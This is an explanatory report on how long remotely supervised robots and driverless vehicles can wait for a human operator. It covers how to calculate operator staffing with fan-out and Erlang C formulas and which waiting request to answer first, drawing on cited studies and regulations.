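At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 meters in 10 seconds. Under the regulation, it aims to brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared, so stopping takes at least another 9 seconds and 163 meters. The demand therefore has to come at least 19 seconds, or roughly 525 meters, before the event. For an unexpected event, such as a load falling off a truck, the car issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave much less room.

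This calculation works backward from the harm, as in a process plant, but it assumes that the human never answers. That is safer than relying on an estimate of how fast people respond, because a late answer leaves the car stopped rather than in danger. Similarly, a robot should move to its next fallback if nobody has opened its request within the longest acceptable queue wait, because an operator who opened it later would be using time reserved as a safety margin.

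The regulation offers less guidance on what happens after the stop. The car is supposed to stop in the least risky place it can reach, but if it can't change lanes, it stops in the lane it is already in. It keeps its hazard lights on and waits for someone to move it manually. A car stopped in a highway lane has a new time to harm, probably a short one, and the rules for the maneuver don't limit how long it may stay there. That may be tolerable with a driver on board, but for an empty vehicle, the planner has to repeat the subtraction for the place where it stops.

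In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes the rules as relying more on a company's safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A company may therefore have to work out and defend its own response-time limit rather than copy a figure like the 10 seconds.

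### How long an operator needs to understand the scene

Few published studies measure how quickly remote operators understand a situation, so anyone setting a maximum response time today has to time their own operators. Rudin and colleagues leave the question to future studies, and Waymo's "matter of seconds" does not separate time spent understanding the situation from time spent waiting.

The measured response time depends on where timing starts and stops. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts described a sequence in which the operator receives a notification, connects to the vehicle, assesses the situation and chooses how to help, and then the vehicle has to approve. Timing only from when the video appears to when the operator clicks leaves out the connection and the approval.

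The robot's situation can also get worse while the operator catches up. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calls this period the "switching interval". In its model, a neglected robot's performance keeps falling until the operator has regained awareness of it, so the operator has to return before performance reaches the acceptable minimum. The same subtraction applies here, with unacceptably poor performance in place of harm.

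#### An experiment with up to four requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated cars through highway road works. Between one and four cars needed help at the same time, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through, an average of 30 seconds per car when there were four. Participants chose among paths the car suggested, placed points for it to follow, or drew its path with the mouse.

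As the number of cars rose, participants missed more requests and left requests unattended for longer. Missed requests rose most steeply when participants had to draw the path. Participants neglected requests least when they chose a suggested path, at every level of demand. Average workload scores on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

The experiment did not isolate the time participants needed to understand each scene. Its absolute results may not carry over to a working center, because the participants were novices with an average age of 24 who played video games for about 13 hours a week, and the simulation had no network delay. The comparison between conditions is still useful, because participants spent more than a quarter of their viewing time on the panel showing a second car when several cars were waiting. A decision time measured with a single request on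 the screen is likely to be too short for a busy evening, when the limit matters most.

#### Why a driver's 2.72 seconds is the wrong number

Drivers taking over from automation are much better studied, but their average time of 2.72 seconds is a poor substitute because response times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that figure as an average of study means. The slowest of those means was nearly 20 seconds, so some drivers in that study must have taken even longer. In another set of 1,143 takeovers, the mean ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the car's manufacturer.

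Takeover time ends when the driver takes control, which can happen before the driver understands much of the situation. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites studies of gaze and behavior suggesting that drivers need additional time after taking over to notice everything relevant. A driver can start by holding the wheel straight while working out the rest, but a remote operator who has to say which lane is open can't send a useful answer until they know which one it is.

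A driver has a direct view of the road and, even while reading a phone, knows which road they are on and feels the car brake. A remote operator may have been looking at a different city three seconds earlier. Even so, Rudin and colleagues report that using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time, and that heavier traffic and more complex situations added further time.

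Some differences favor the operator, who sits at a desk expecting requests and usually deals with a vehicle that has already stopped. Urgency makes drivers faster, so an operator handling a stopped vehicle may reasonably take longer and give a better answer. The driver studies are useful for learning what slows people down, but not for estimating how many seconds an operator needs.

People also tend to use extra time if they have it. Rudin and colleagues describe a simulation in which pilots had either 6 or 10 minutes' warning of a conflict with another aircraft. They could adjust their course in less than a minute, but considered 6 minutes too short. With 10 minutes, they could spend up to 4 waiting to see whether the other aircraft would give way first. An operator who knows that a parked robot can wait 10 minutes may take much longer over it than over a robot in traffic, so each kind of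 request needs to be timed separately.

### Three illustrative limits

Suppose operators need 15 seconds to understand a request and decide, and robots need 5 seconds to act. One robot is still moving and will reach a closed lane in 30 seconds. Another has stopped in a live traffic lane, where the planner will accept an obstruction for up to 3 minutes. A third has parked in a loading bay that a truck needs in 12 minutes.

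| | Still moving | Stopped in a live lane | Parked safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time to understand and decide | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time to act | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Margin | 5 seconds | 40 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Longest acceptable queue wait | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Maximum response time | 25 seconds | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 10 minutes 20 seconds |

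The parked robot has 24 times as long as the moving one before harm occurs, but its request can wait 120 times as long. This is because the operator's 15 seconds and the robot's 5 seconds take up two-thirds of the moving robot's time and less than 3 percent of the parked robot's. Shortening decisions by five seconds would double the moving robot's acceptable wait and hardly affect the parked robot's.

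Errors in the estimates also matter more for the moving robot than in the live-lane case. Suppose operators take 15 seconds on average, but one decision in ten takes at least 25. After a five-second wait, such a decision takes effect no earlier than 35 seconds after the request, when the moving robot has already reached the closed lane. The same decision would use less than a third of the margin for the live lane. The planner should therefore subtract a time that nearly all decisions meet, such as 19 in 20, instead of the average. For the moving robot, subtracting even 25 seconds gives a negative result.

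The margins in the table are judgments, and they are not generous. If the planner followed Bridges and allowed only half the time to harm for the whole response, the live-lane request could wait 70 seconds and the parked robot's request 5 minutes 40 seconds. The moving robot would have 15 seconds for work that takes 20. Only the parked robot would also meet his five-minute minimum for a control room.

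Plant minimums are a good reason to doubt the five-second limit, although they may be too strict for robots, since confirming that a traffic light is dark is easier than finding out why a column is overheating. The five-second limit would be expensive to staff, and a small surprise would make the operator miss it. An operator's answer can help the moving robot avoid an unnecessary stop, but the robot should be able to avoid the closed lane without that answer.

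### What a single number leaves out

#### The same stop is more dangerous at some hours

Time to harm varies between stops, even at the same place. Suppose a train passes a crossing every 30 minutes and a robot gets stuck there at a random moment. The next train is 15 minutes away on average, but in one case out of ten it arrives within 3 minutes. A planner who used the average might allow 10 minutes for a response, but a response that took all 10 minutes would come too late in a third of cases. To be late in only one case out of a hundred, the response would have to take effect within 18 seconds, which is less than the 20 seconds that the operator and robot need in the examples above.

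How long a robot can safely stay stopped on a road depends on traffic, light and who is likely to be there. A stop beside a school might be harmless at eleven in the morning and dangerous at three in the afternoon. A center can keep separate limits for different places and hours, or set one limit for the worst hour, which will often be stricter than necessary. A single limit costs more but is simpler, and it doesn't require anyone to keep a map of school hours up to date.

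The maximum response time can also change after the request arrives. A robotaxi parked across a fire station's driveway might have a limit of ten minutes, but if a fire engine has to leave, someone needs to respond immediately. The center therefore has to recalculate the limit when conditions change.

#### Some harm has no deadline

A blocked lane causes harm gradually, unlike a train or a falling box, which causes it at a particular moment. Suppose ten cars a minute arrive behind a stopped robotaxi and none can get past. After two minutes, 20 cars are waiting, and their delays add up to 20 minutes. After four minutes, 40 cars are waiting, and the total is 80 minutes. Doubling the wait has quadrupled the total delay, even before counting the time the line needs to clear.

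The three-minute limit for the live lane marks when the planner or a regulator has decided an obstruction becomes unacceptable, not a point where the harm suddenly increases. They should record the reason for the limit, because operators may otherwise treat an obstruction of 2 minutes 59 seconds as harmless. If an ambulance is in the line, delay matters from the start. By the King County formula, a two-minute obstruction lowers predicted survival by 11 percentage points for a patient in cardiac arrest who has received no care, even though the center has met its limit.

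#### Other people do much of the waiting

That patient never appears on the operator's screen, and neither does the bus passenger three vehicles back or the wheelchair user who turned around before reaching the delivery robot. A company that estimates time to harm from its own records will mostly find damage to its robots and complaints from its customers, so it will set the limit too long. It has to ask those who bear the other delays, such as transit agencies, fire departments and disability groups.

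California has started to limit how long companies can take to respond. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that the state's new rules followed incidents in which robotaxis stalled in busy intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. According to The Robot Report, officials can also send an electronic order to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out of the area or around it.

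The 30-second rule limits how long a firefighter waits for someone to answer a call, so a company could comply and still leave its car in front of the hydrant. The two-minute rule is closer to a response-time limit because it covers what the vehicles have to do. Both rules are easy to enforce because neither depends on where a vehicle has stopped, but for the same reason they can't replace the subtraction. A robot stopped on a rail crossing may not have 30 seconds, and no firefighter is there to call.

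## Calculating how many operators the limit requires

Once planners know how long each robot can wait, they can calculate how many operators must be on duty so that almost no robot waits longer. Researchers in human-robot interaction started with the simpler question of how many robots one person can keep working at once.

### Taking turns

Olsen and Goodrich call this number fan-out. They calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a set level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on the robot at each turn:

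fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. During those nine minutes the operator can attend to nine other robots for a minute each, so the fan-out is ten, including the first robot.

The formula describes the operator's workload but not the consequences of waiting. It assumes that robots need help in perfect rotation, so no two need it at once. It also gives the same answer for a robot that stops at a curb and one that stops on a rail crossing, as long as both stop making progress after nine minutes. Olsen and Goodrich add that an operator can remember only a limited amount about each robot, and that each interaction takes more effort as the team grows.

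Neglect time is hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated it by giving simulated robots random starting points and goals and timing how long they made progress. These estimates were too high because, in practice, people redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end and gave short, easy goals to robots they did not trust. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

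A robot center also has to record queue wait and handling time separately, because counting both as interaction time can make the fan-out look too low. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs laboratory robots and asks a person for help with jobs such as moving a cable. In one run of just over four hours, the agent spent 21 minutes 25 seconds waiting for its operator, which includes the time before the operator responded and the time the operator spent helping. If the operator was busy for all 21 minutes, the fan-out would be about 11. If the operator was busy for only a quarter of them, it would be about 42.

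### Adding the waits

Cummings and other colleagues later extended the formula by adding the robot's average wait to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait) + 1

The wait includes time in the queue while the operator helps another robot, and time before the operator notices that the robot needs help. It excludes time when the robot performs poorly while the operator is helping it.

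Crandall and Cummings tested both formulas in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007). In eight-minute sessions, twelve people guided teams of simulated robots through a maze to collect objects. Their score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze when time ran out. People did best with four to six robots. The fan-out values below are calculated from the average times in the experiment.

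| Robots in the team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait | Fan-out without the wait | Fan-out with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 seconds | 22 seconds | 9 seconds | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 17 seconds | 37 seconds | 27 seconds | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 16 seconds | 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 16 seconds | 52 seconds | 68 seconds | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The prediction depends heavily on which team the researchers observed if the formula leaves out the wait, and is consistent but much too low if the formula includes it. One likely reason for the low prediction is that the operator spends most of a robot's wait helping other robots, so adding the wait to the interaction time counts some of the operator's work twice. The wait also results from the team's size, so it is an awkward input for a formula meant to find the right size.

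The observed limit of four to six robots also depends on the fallback in this game. With eight robots, each spent about half its time waiting. During the session, the only penalty for waiting was missed points for uncollected objects. When the session ended, every robot still in the maze counted as lost. If a robot had been lost after 30 seconds without attention, the best team would probably have been smaller.

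The fan-out formula can also underestimate how many robots one person can manage. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found that when task lengths and intervals vary, the largest manageable team is at least as large as the formula predicts. This makes sense if the goal is to get more work done, because irregular requests leave the operator with idle time that extra robots can fill. But extra robots also make the others wait longer, so Mau's result doesn't justify adding robots when there is a strict limit on waiting time.

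### The chance of waiting too long

A planner with a response-time limit needs to know how often a wait will exceed it. Call centers calculate this with the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller has to wait at all. Multiplying that chance by a second factor gives the chance that the wait lasts longer than a chosen time.

Let *c* be the number of operators on duty, *s* the average handling time, and *D* the longest acceptable queue wait. Multiplying the request rate by *s* gives *a*, the average number of operators who are busy at once. Then:

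chance of waiting longer than D = C(c, a) × exp(−(c − a) × D ÷ s)

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. C(c, a) is the chance that every operator is busy when a request arrives:

C(c, a) = T ÷ (S + T)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

T = (aᶜ/c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. S represents the situations in which at least one operator is free, and T those in which all are busy. The formula works only if *c* is larger than *a*, because otherwise requests arrive at least as fast as the operators can finish them.

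Suppose 30 robots each ask for help once an hour on average, and handling a request takes one minute on average. Requests then arrive at a rate of 0.5 a minute, so *a* is 0.5. With two operators, S is 1.5 and T is about 0.167, so C is 0.1, which means one request in ten has to wait. The chance of waiting more than two minutes is 0.1 × exp(−3), or about 5 in 1,000.

### A fleet of 300 robots

Now suppose the fleet has 300 robots that request help just as often, so *a* is 5. The planner allows at most 1 request in 1,000 to wait longer than the limit, and wants average occupancy of at most 80 percent so that operators can recover between requests. The three limits are the longest acceptable queue waits calculated earlier for a robot still moving, one stopped in a live lane and one parked safely.

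| Longest acceptable queue wait | Operators needed | Late requests per 1,000 | Occupancy | Robots per operator | With one operator fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 14 | 0.3 | 36% | 21 | 1.1 late requests per 1,000 |
| 2 minutes | 8 | 0.4 | 63% | 38 | 5.9 late requests per 1,000 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | Almost none | 71% | 43 | Occupancy of 83% |

The robots, the questions and the time per question are the same in every row, yet the five-second limit requires twice as many operators as the ten-minute limit. Six operators would be enough for the ten-minute limit, with about 3 in 100,000 requests answered late, but the planner needs a seventh to meet the occupancy cap.

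The fan-out formula gives a very different answer. A robot that needs one minute of attention in every hour has a fan-out of 60, so five operators would appear to be enough for 300 robots. But they would have to be busy every minute of the day, with no spare time to catch up when requests bunched together.

A longer fallback reduces the number of operators needed only until that number reaches seven, the minimum set by the occupancy cap. Eight operators can meet any limit down to about 1 minute 42 seconds, and seven can meet one of 2 minutes 53 seconds, so extending the limit from three minutes to ten doesn't reduce the number further. Small extensions matter more for short limits, where going from 6 seconds to 16 reduces the number by one.

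The request rate matters just as much. If the robots ask for help twice as often, the two-minute limit requires 13 operators instead of 8. Engineers could lengthen the limit from five seconds to two minutes by having robots stop and ask sooner, but this might double the number of requests. The center would then save one operator instead of six.

#### Small fleets and large fleets

Fleet size also affects which condition determines staffing. These figures use the same request rate per robot, handling time, target for late requests and occupancy cap.

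| Robots | Operators for 5 seconds | Operators for 2 minutes | Operators for 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 300 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 63 | 63 |

For 30 robots, one operator would be busy only half the time, well below the occupancy cap, but could not meet any of the three limits, so the waiting condition determines staffing in the whole row. For 3,000 robots, the occupancy cap requires 63 operators, and only the five-second limit requires more. In a large center, an operator is nearly always about to finish a request, so even a robot that finds all operators busy rarely waits long.

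The fallback determines the number of operators when the fleet is small or the robots cannot wait long. Otherwise, workload determines it. A company that grows from 30 robots to 3,000 could go from 10 robots per operator to about 48 at the two-minute limit without improving the robots. A startup therefore cannot safely copy the ratio of a large competitor, even if their robots are identical.

These savings depend on every operator being able to answer every request. If a company divides its operators into specialized teams, each team behaves like a smaller center. Assigning each operator a fixed group of robots divides the center even further.

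The time limit can greatly affect how many robots one operator can supervise. Suppose each operator has two robots and nobody covers for a colleague. When one robot asks for help, there is about a 1 in 60 chance that the operator is busy with the other. If handling times vary as the formula assumes, 13.5 percent of those waits last more than two minutes. That makes about 2.3 late requests per 1,000, so two robots are too many under a two-minute limit. With a ten-minute limit, the same operator could supervise about 24 robots.

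All these figures are for operators on duty. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the equivalent of 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Keeping eight operators on duty therefore requires a staff of at least 34, before holidays and sick leave.

### An estimate modeled on air traffic control

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, used similar formulas to estimate how many remote drivers the United States would need if driverless vehicles made up 10 percent of its fleet. They modeled their proposal on air traffic control. In one version, regional centers hand traveling vehicles over to each other, as controllers do with airplanes.

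The estimate starts with the number of miles Americans drive, taken from a 2017 national survey. It assumes that the automated system needs a human to take over (a disengagement) once every 11,000 miles, the best rate any company reported in California for 2018. Each disengagement occupies a remote driver for ten minutes on average.

Hampshire and colleagues considered several requirements. A vehicle that finds every remote driver busy leaves the system in the blocking model and waits in a queue in the delay model. They also calculated what happens when requests arrive in bursts.

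| Requirement at the busiest time | New York | Phoenix | Rochester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking: 1 vehicle in 1,000 gives up | 103 | 43 | 15 |
| Delay: 1 vehicle in 1,000 has to wait | 107 | 44 | 15 |
| Delay: vehicles that wait do so for 20 seconds on average | 108 | 57 | 36 |
| Highly bursty requests | 122 | 54 | 20 |

The blocking model assumes that a request disappears if every operator is busy, while the delay model assumes that it waits. A request can disappear safely only if the vehicle solves the problem itself or someone else deals with it. A car that pulls over and stays there still needs help, so it belongs in the delay model. But that model also assumes a car can wait indefinitely without causing harm, which is reasonable for a car at a curb but dangerous for one stopped on a rail crossing.

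The two models give nearly the same staffing because the target is so strict. If only one vehicle in a thousand finds every remote driver busy, what that vehicle does next has little effect on the total. A company that wanted to save money by hiring fewer remote drivers and letting more cars wait would have to know what a car does when no one answers.

The choice of target can greatly affect how many remote drivers a city needs. Because each task takes ten minutes, meeting the 20-second requirement for delayed vehicles takes about 30 more remote drivers than the average load. That makes little difference in New York but more than doubles the number in Rochester, where 15 remote drivers would already be enough for 999 vehicles in 1,000 to get help without waiting.

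Hampshire and colleagues report the same staffing for a requirement that only 0.1 percent of those waits exceed 60 seconds. Their figures fit the formula only if its natural logarithm is replaced with a base-10 one. With the correct logarithm, every city would need about 39 more remote drivers.

Their headline result, that one remote driver can replace 14,840 human drivers, is also misleading. They divide about 200 million miles a year per remote driver by the 13,476 miles the average American drives. But only a tenth of those 200 million miles are driverless, so the comparable number is about 1,480.

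Other inputs may make the estimate too high or too low. The figure of 17,000 disengagements in the busiest hour looks too high, since the same assumptions give only about 52,000 for the entire day. But vehicles can also request help in many situations that would not count as disengagements. Waymo has about one agent for every 43 vehicles, which suggests that demand for help is much greater than disengagement rates imply.

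### When many robots ask at once

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Real fleets violate these assumptions in several ways, some of which hardly matter.

A waiting robot usually sends no new requests, so the request rate falls a little as the queue grows. In the fleet of 300, about five robots are getting help at any time, which lowers the rate by less than 2 percent. The effect is larger in a small, busy team, such as the eight maze robots that spent half their time waiting. In both cases the formula slightly overstates the staff required, unless waiting robots block others and cause more requests, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

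An error in the average rate is much more serious. Suppose eight operators are on duty to meet the two-minute limit, and rain makes the 300 robots send 50 percent more requests. Occupancy rises from 63 to 94 percent, and the share of late requests rises from 0.4 to about 300 per 1,000. A planner should therefore use the request rate from the busiest hour of a bad day, not the yearly average.

Requests also cluster when robots share a problem. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree that stops one vehicle and then those behind it. They model these bursts by setting the variance of the number of requests above its mean. With a variance four times the mean, New York needs 18 percent more remote drivers than in the blocking model, and Rochester needs a third more.

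A sudden burst of requests can be worse than these percentages suggest. Suppose a power cut makes 40 of the 300 robots request help at the same moment, when all eight operators are free, and each request takes exactly one minute. The operators handle eight requests at a time, so the last eight robots wait four minutes, and 16 in total wait longer than the two-minute limit. At 7,200 requests a day, the planner's target allows about seven late requests, so one power cut uses up more than two days' allowance, even without counting the ordinary requests that arrive behind the 40.

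Fourteen operators could open all 40 requests within two minutes. If the robots could wait ten minutes, seven operators would be enough, because the last request would wait five minutes. A fallback that lasts ten minutes instead of three doesn't reduce the number of operators needed on an ordinary day, but it helps the center handle a burst like this.

#### Requests that arrive in batches

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed a staffing method for requests that arrive in large batches. They had in mind a system in which a vehicle approaching an uncertain situation sends many operators simulations of what might happen. The vehicle collects their answers before it arrives and uses the one that fits the actual situation. A single vehicle can therefore occupy a hundred operators for a minute.

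The calculated result for New York is 27.1 operators for each task in a batch, assuming all vehicles are driverless. Batches of 100 tasks would require 2,710 operators, and batches of 200 twice as many. The number of operators needed grows more slowly than the frequency of requests. Los Angeles has slightly more than twice as much driving as Minneapolis but needs only 84 percent more operators for the same batch size.

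Daw and colleagues warn that a planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few operators. Suppose, for example, that requests from the fleet of 300 arrive in groups of ten, 30 times an hour, instead of one at a time. If there are always enough operators, five are still busy on average, but the standard deviation, or how far the number typically is from that average, rises from 2.2 to 5.2. An occupancy report would show nothing unusual because the average workload is the same.

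Their later version, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2025), applies the problem to services in general, because many kinds of requests arrive at nearly the same time. At a robot center, the important batches are more likely to come from a storm, a network fault or a bad software update than from simulated scenes.

#### A whole city at once

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) describes an extreme case. In 2013, officials asked people in the Boston area to stay indoors while police searched for a bombing suspect. In a future emergency, a government might enforce such a request by closing roads on the digital maps that driverless vehicles use, or by jamming the vehicles' communications. Passengers might then want remote drivers to take over.

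Goodall had estimated that 19,072 remote drivers working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help for every 397 hours of operation. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If all of them requested help at once, there would be nearly eight requests for every remote driver in the country, and many of those drivers would be off duty.

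Even if all 19,072 remote drivers were at work and needed only five minutes per vehicle, the last vehicles would wait about 35 minutes. Driving people home would take longer. If the government had jammed communications, the drivers could not connect to the vehicles. Hiring enough people for such a day would make no sense, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on where the vehicles stopped and whether their passengers could get out.

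### How much work one operator can take

The 80 percent occupancy cap is a judgment, and it determines staffing whenever robots can wait a long time. Rudin and colleagues describe two ways a center can replace it with a limit based on evidence. The center can measure operators' workload, or it can add robots until the system starts to fail.

Measuring workload can reveal problems that occupancy doesn't show. Rudin and colleagues cite a study of whether one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds. It divided workload into cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech components. An operator who is busy 60 percent of the time may still be overloaded when two people talk at once during a difficult request. But someone still has to analyze what goes wrong during overload before deciding how much is acceptable.

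Testing the whole system avoids that analysis, but the tests have to cover a wide range of conditions. For commercial drones, American regulators require tests in 13 categories, including weather, route complexity and the number of aircraft per pilot. A company does not have to explain how it chose its ratio of aircraft to pilots.

Studies of nurses connect the two approaches. Rudin and colleagues cite one that compared ratios of four to eight patients per nurse and found the highest mortality, and the lowest cost, at eight. Another, in intensive care, found that survival dropped significantly when nurses' workload exceeded 52 points on a standard scale. Rudin and colleagues suggest that workload measurements might therefore substitute for outcomes, which would help robot centers because serious accidents are rare. However, patients can also get worse while a nurse is busy elsewhere, so the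 studies may reflect the danger of waiting as well as the effects of overwork.

#### The case for workload as the real limit

A control room manager might object that these calculations of waiting time miss the main problem, which is that people make mistakes when they have too much to do. Even a robot that can safely wait all day can receive a bad instruction. On this view, overload and the strain of switching between tasks limit the number of robots per operator, however safe the fallback is.

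Good evidence supports part of this. Rudin and colleagues report a study in which people's awareness of a situation declined under a higher mental load, even during routine tasks they had practiced. *Attune* (2026), which is about remote robot monitoring, adds that poorly designed interfaces can increase workload and draw attention to the wrong things.

Operators may also fail to notice that they have too much to do. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, found that people could not effectively manage more than about six vehicles in a similar maze task. Yet participants who had eight sent more than six into the maze, on average, within the first minute. In the last minute, they rushed to reroute vehicles they had left inside, often too late. A center should therefore not rely on its operators to say when they have reached their limit.

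The evidence on switching is less clear. In the 2007 maze experiment, switching between robots took about 1.7 seconds regardless of the team's size, and interactions became slightly shorter as the team grew. But all the robots were on one map, and an operator who switches from a blocked street in Phoenix to a flooded one in Miami has much more to take in.

Even a short switching time can increase the number of operators required. Suppose switching adds 15 seconds to each one-minute request in the fleet of 300. With eight operators, occupancy rises from 63 to 78 percent, still below the cap, but requests that miss the two-minute limit rise from 0.4 to 25 per 1,000. The center needs ten operators to bring that rate back below 1 per 1,000. The objection is therefore correct that workload limits staffing, but here the extra work makes waits too long while occupancy is still below the cap.

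A lower cap would make the fallback less important. If workload measurements showed that operators should be busy no more than 60 percent of the time, the fleet would need nine operators for both the two-minute and the ten-minute limit. The five-second limit would still need 14. Those 14 operators would be idle almost two-thirds of the time, and people who monitor machines for long periods with little to do also perform worse. Rudin and colleagues suggest giving them suitable secondary tasks, though switching away from a task that is hard to put down would take up part of the five seconds.

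Remote driving is the clearest case in which workload determines staffing. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulates Dutch trucks that stay parked until a remote driver is free and then need that driver for the whole trip. For every ten trucks, the company needed at most six remote drivers to avoid any delay, and as few as four if it accepted a small delay. Letting trucks wait in a safe place reduced the number of remote drivers needed by up to a third, but the ratio stayed far below 38 trucks per person because each driver can drive only one truck at a time.

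## Deciding which waiting robot to answer first

The Erlang C figures above are based on operators taking requests in the order they arrive. When several robots are waiting and some can wait longer than others, answering them in a different order may get them all an answer in time without adding staff.

### Four rules for choosing the next request

First come, first served is the easiest rule to run, because it requires no information about the robots. Under shortest job first, the operator opens the request that will probably take the least time. This gives the lowest average wait, because a long request delays every request behind it. Under least time remaining, the operator opens the request with the least time left before it exceeds its maximum acceptable wait in the queue. A center can also show operators a list of all waiting requests and let them choose.

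Suppose an operator finishes a request and finds three driverless taxis waiting.

| Taxi's position | Order of arrival | Handling time | Time left to open the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked in a loading bay | First | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Stopped in a live lane | Second | 1 minute | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Blocking an ambulance entrance | Third | 1 minute 30 seconds | 30 seconds |

The next table shows how much longer each taxi waits under each rule.

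| Rule | Loading bay | Live lane | Ambulance entrance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | None | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Shortest job first | 2 minutes 30 seconds | None | 1 minute | 1 minute 10 seconds |
| Least time remaining | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 1 minute 30 seconds | None | 1 minute 20 seconds |

First come, first served misses the time limits for the live lane and the ambulance entrance. Shortest job first gives the shortest average wait but reaches the ambulance entrance request 30 seconds too late. Least time remaining meets all three limits, and its average wait is only 10 seconds longer than that of shortest job first.

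Answering the request with the least time left can still fail if one request takes much longer than the others. Suppose a 10-minute request has 90 seconds left and a 1-minute request has 2 minutes left. If the operator opens the 10-minute request first, the other waits 10 minutes and misses its limit. In the opposite order, the operator opens both on time. Sorting requests by time left plus handling time fixes this. For one operator working through requests that are already waiting, this order meets every limit if any order can, provided the estimates are right.

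Some harm, such as the delay behind a blocked lane, has no clear deadline. For these cases, *Respect Your Emotion* (2019) offers a rule that puts first the robots for which the benefit of help is falling fastest. The rule can also turn some requests away. Comparing every possible order becomes impractical in a large fleet, so *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) calculates each robot's priority separately.

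### One request at a time or the whole queue

Sorting the queue helps only if operators can follow the order without losing track of what is happening. Lewis, Chien and colleagues describe two experiments on this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Participants who had never controlled robots searched a simulated building for disaster victims through the robots' cameras. They also had to rescue robots that failed.

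In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. In one session, they had to spot failures themselves. In another, a panel listed every failed robot. In the third, the panel showed only the oldest failure until the participant resolved it, then showed the next. All failures were equally difficult, so the order in which participants resolved them should not have mattered, and showing one failure at a time should have worked as well as showing the full list.

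The single alarm worked less well than the full list. Failures went unattended for a total of 933 seconds with the full list, 1,120 with the single alarm and 1,210 with no alarms, but only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant. Participants also turned to robots that had a victim in view significantly sooner with the full list than with the single alarm. They found about the same number of victims in all three sessions.

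The second experiment had 30 participants, eight robots and four kinds of failure that took different amounts of time to fix. It compared the full list with a display that showed only the oldest failure and another that showed only the failure that was quickest to fix.

| | Full list | Oldest only | Quickest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
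| False victim reports | 1.1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 seconds | 583 seconds | 478 seconds |

In theory, shortest job first should resolve the most failures, unless people choosing freely already follow the same rule. With the shortest-first display, participants resolved about 8 percent more failures than with the oldest-first display, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They resolved slightly fewer than when they chose freely from the full list.

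Lewis and colleagues suggest several reasons why showing one request at a time did worse. Participants learned nothing about the other robots in trouble, so they had to work out the situation again at each switch. People may also switch tasks less efficiently when they don't choose the next one, or may ignore an instruction that conflicts with their own plan. But participants reported more frustration with the full list and missed the most victims with it, perhaps because monitoring and choosing robots took attention away from the cameras.

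From the second experiment, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* that scheduling operators' attention can work. They emphasized that shortest job first statistically tied with the best display on every measure except missed victims, where it came second. But Lewis and colleagues, looking at both experiments, found that directing attention had made people less efficient. Both conclusions fit the data, because the schedule did better than a poor order but no better than letting operators choose for themselves. Neither experiment tested ordering by time remaining.

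### When a computer chooses the robot

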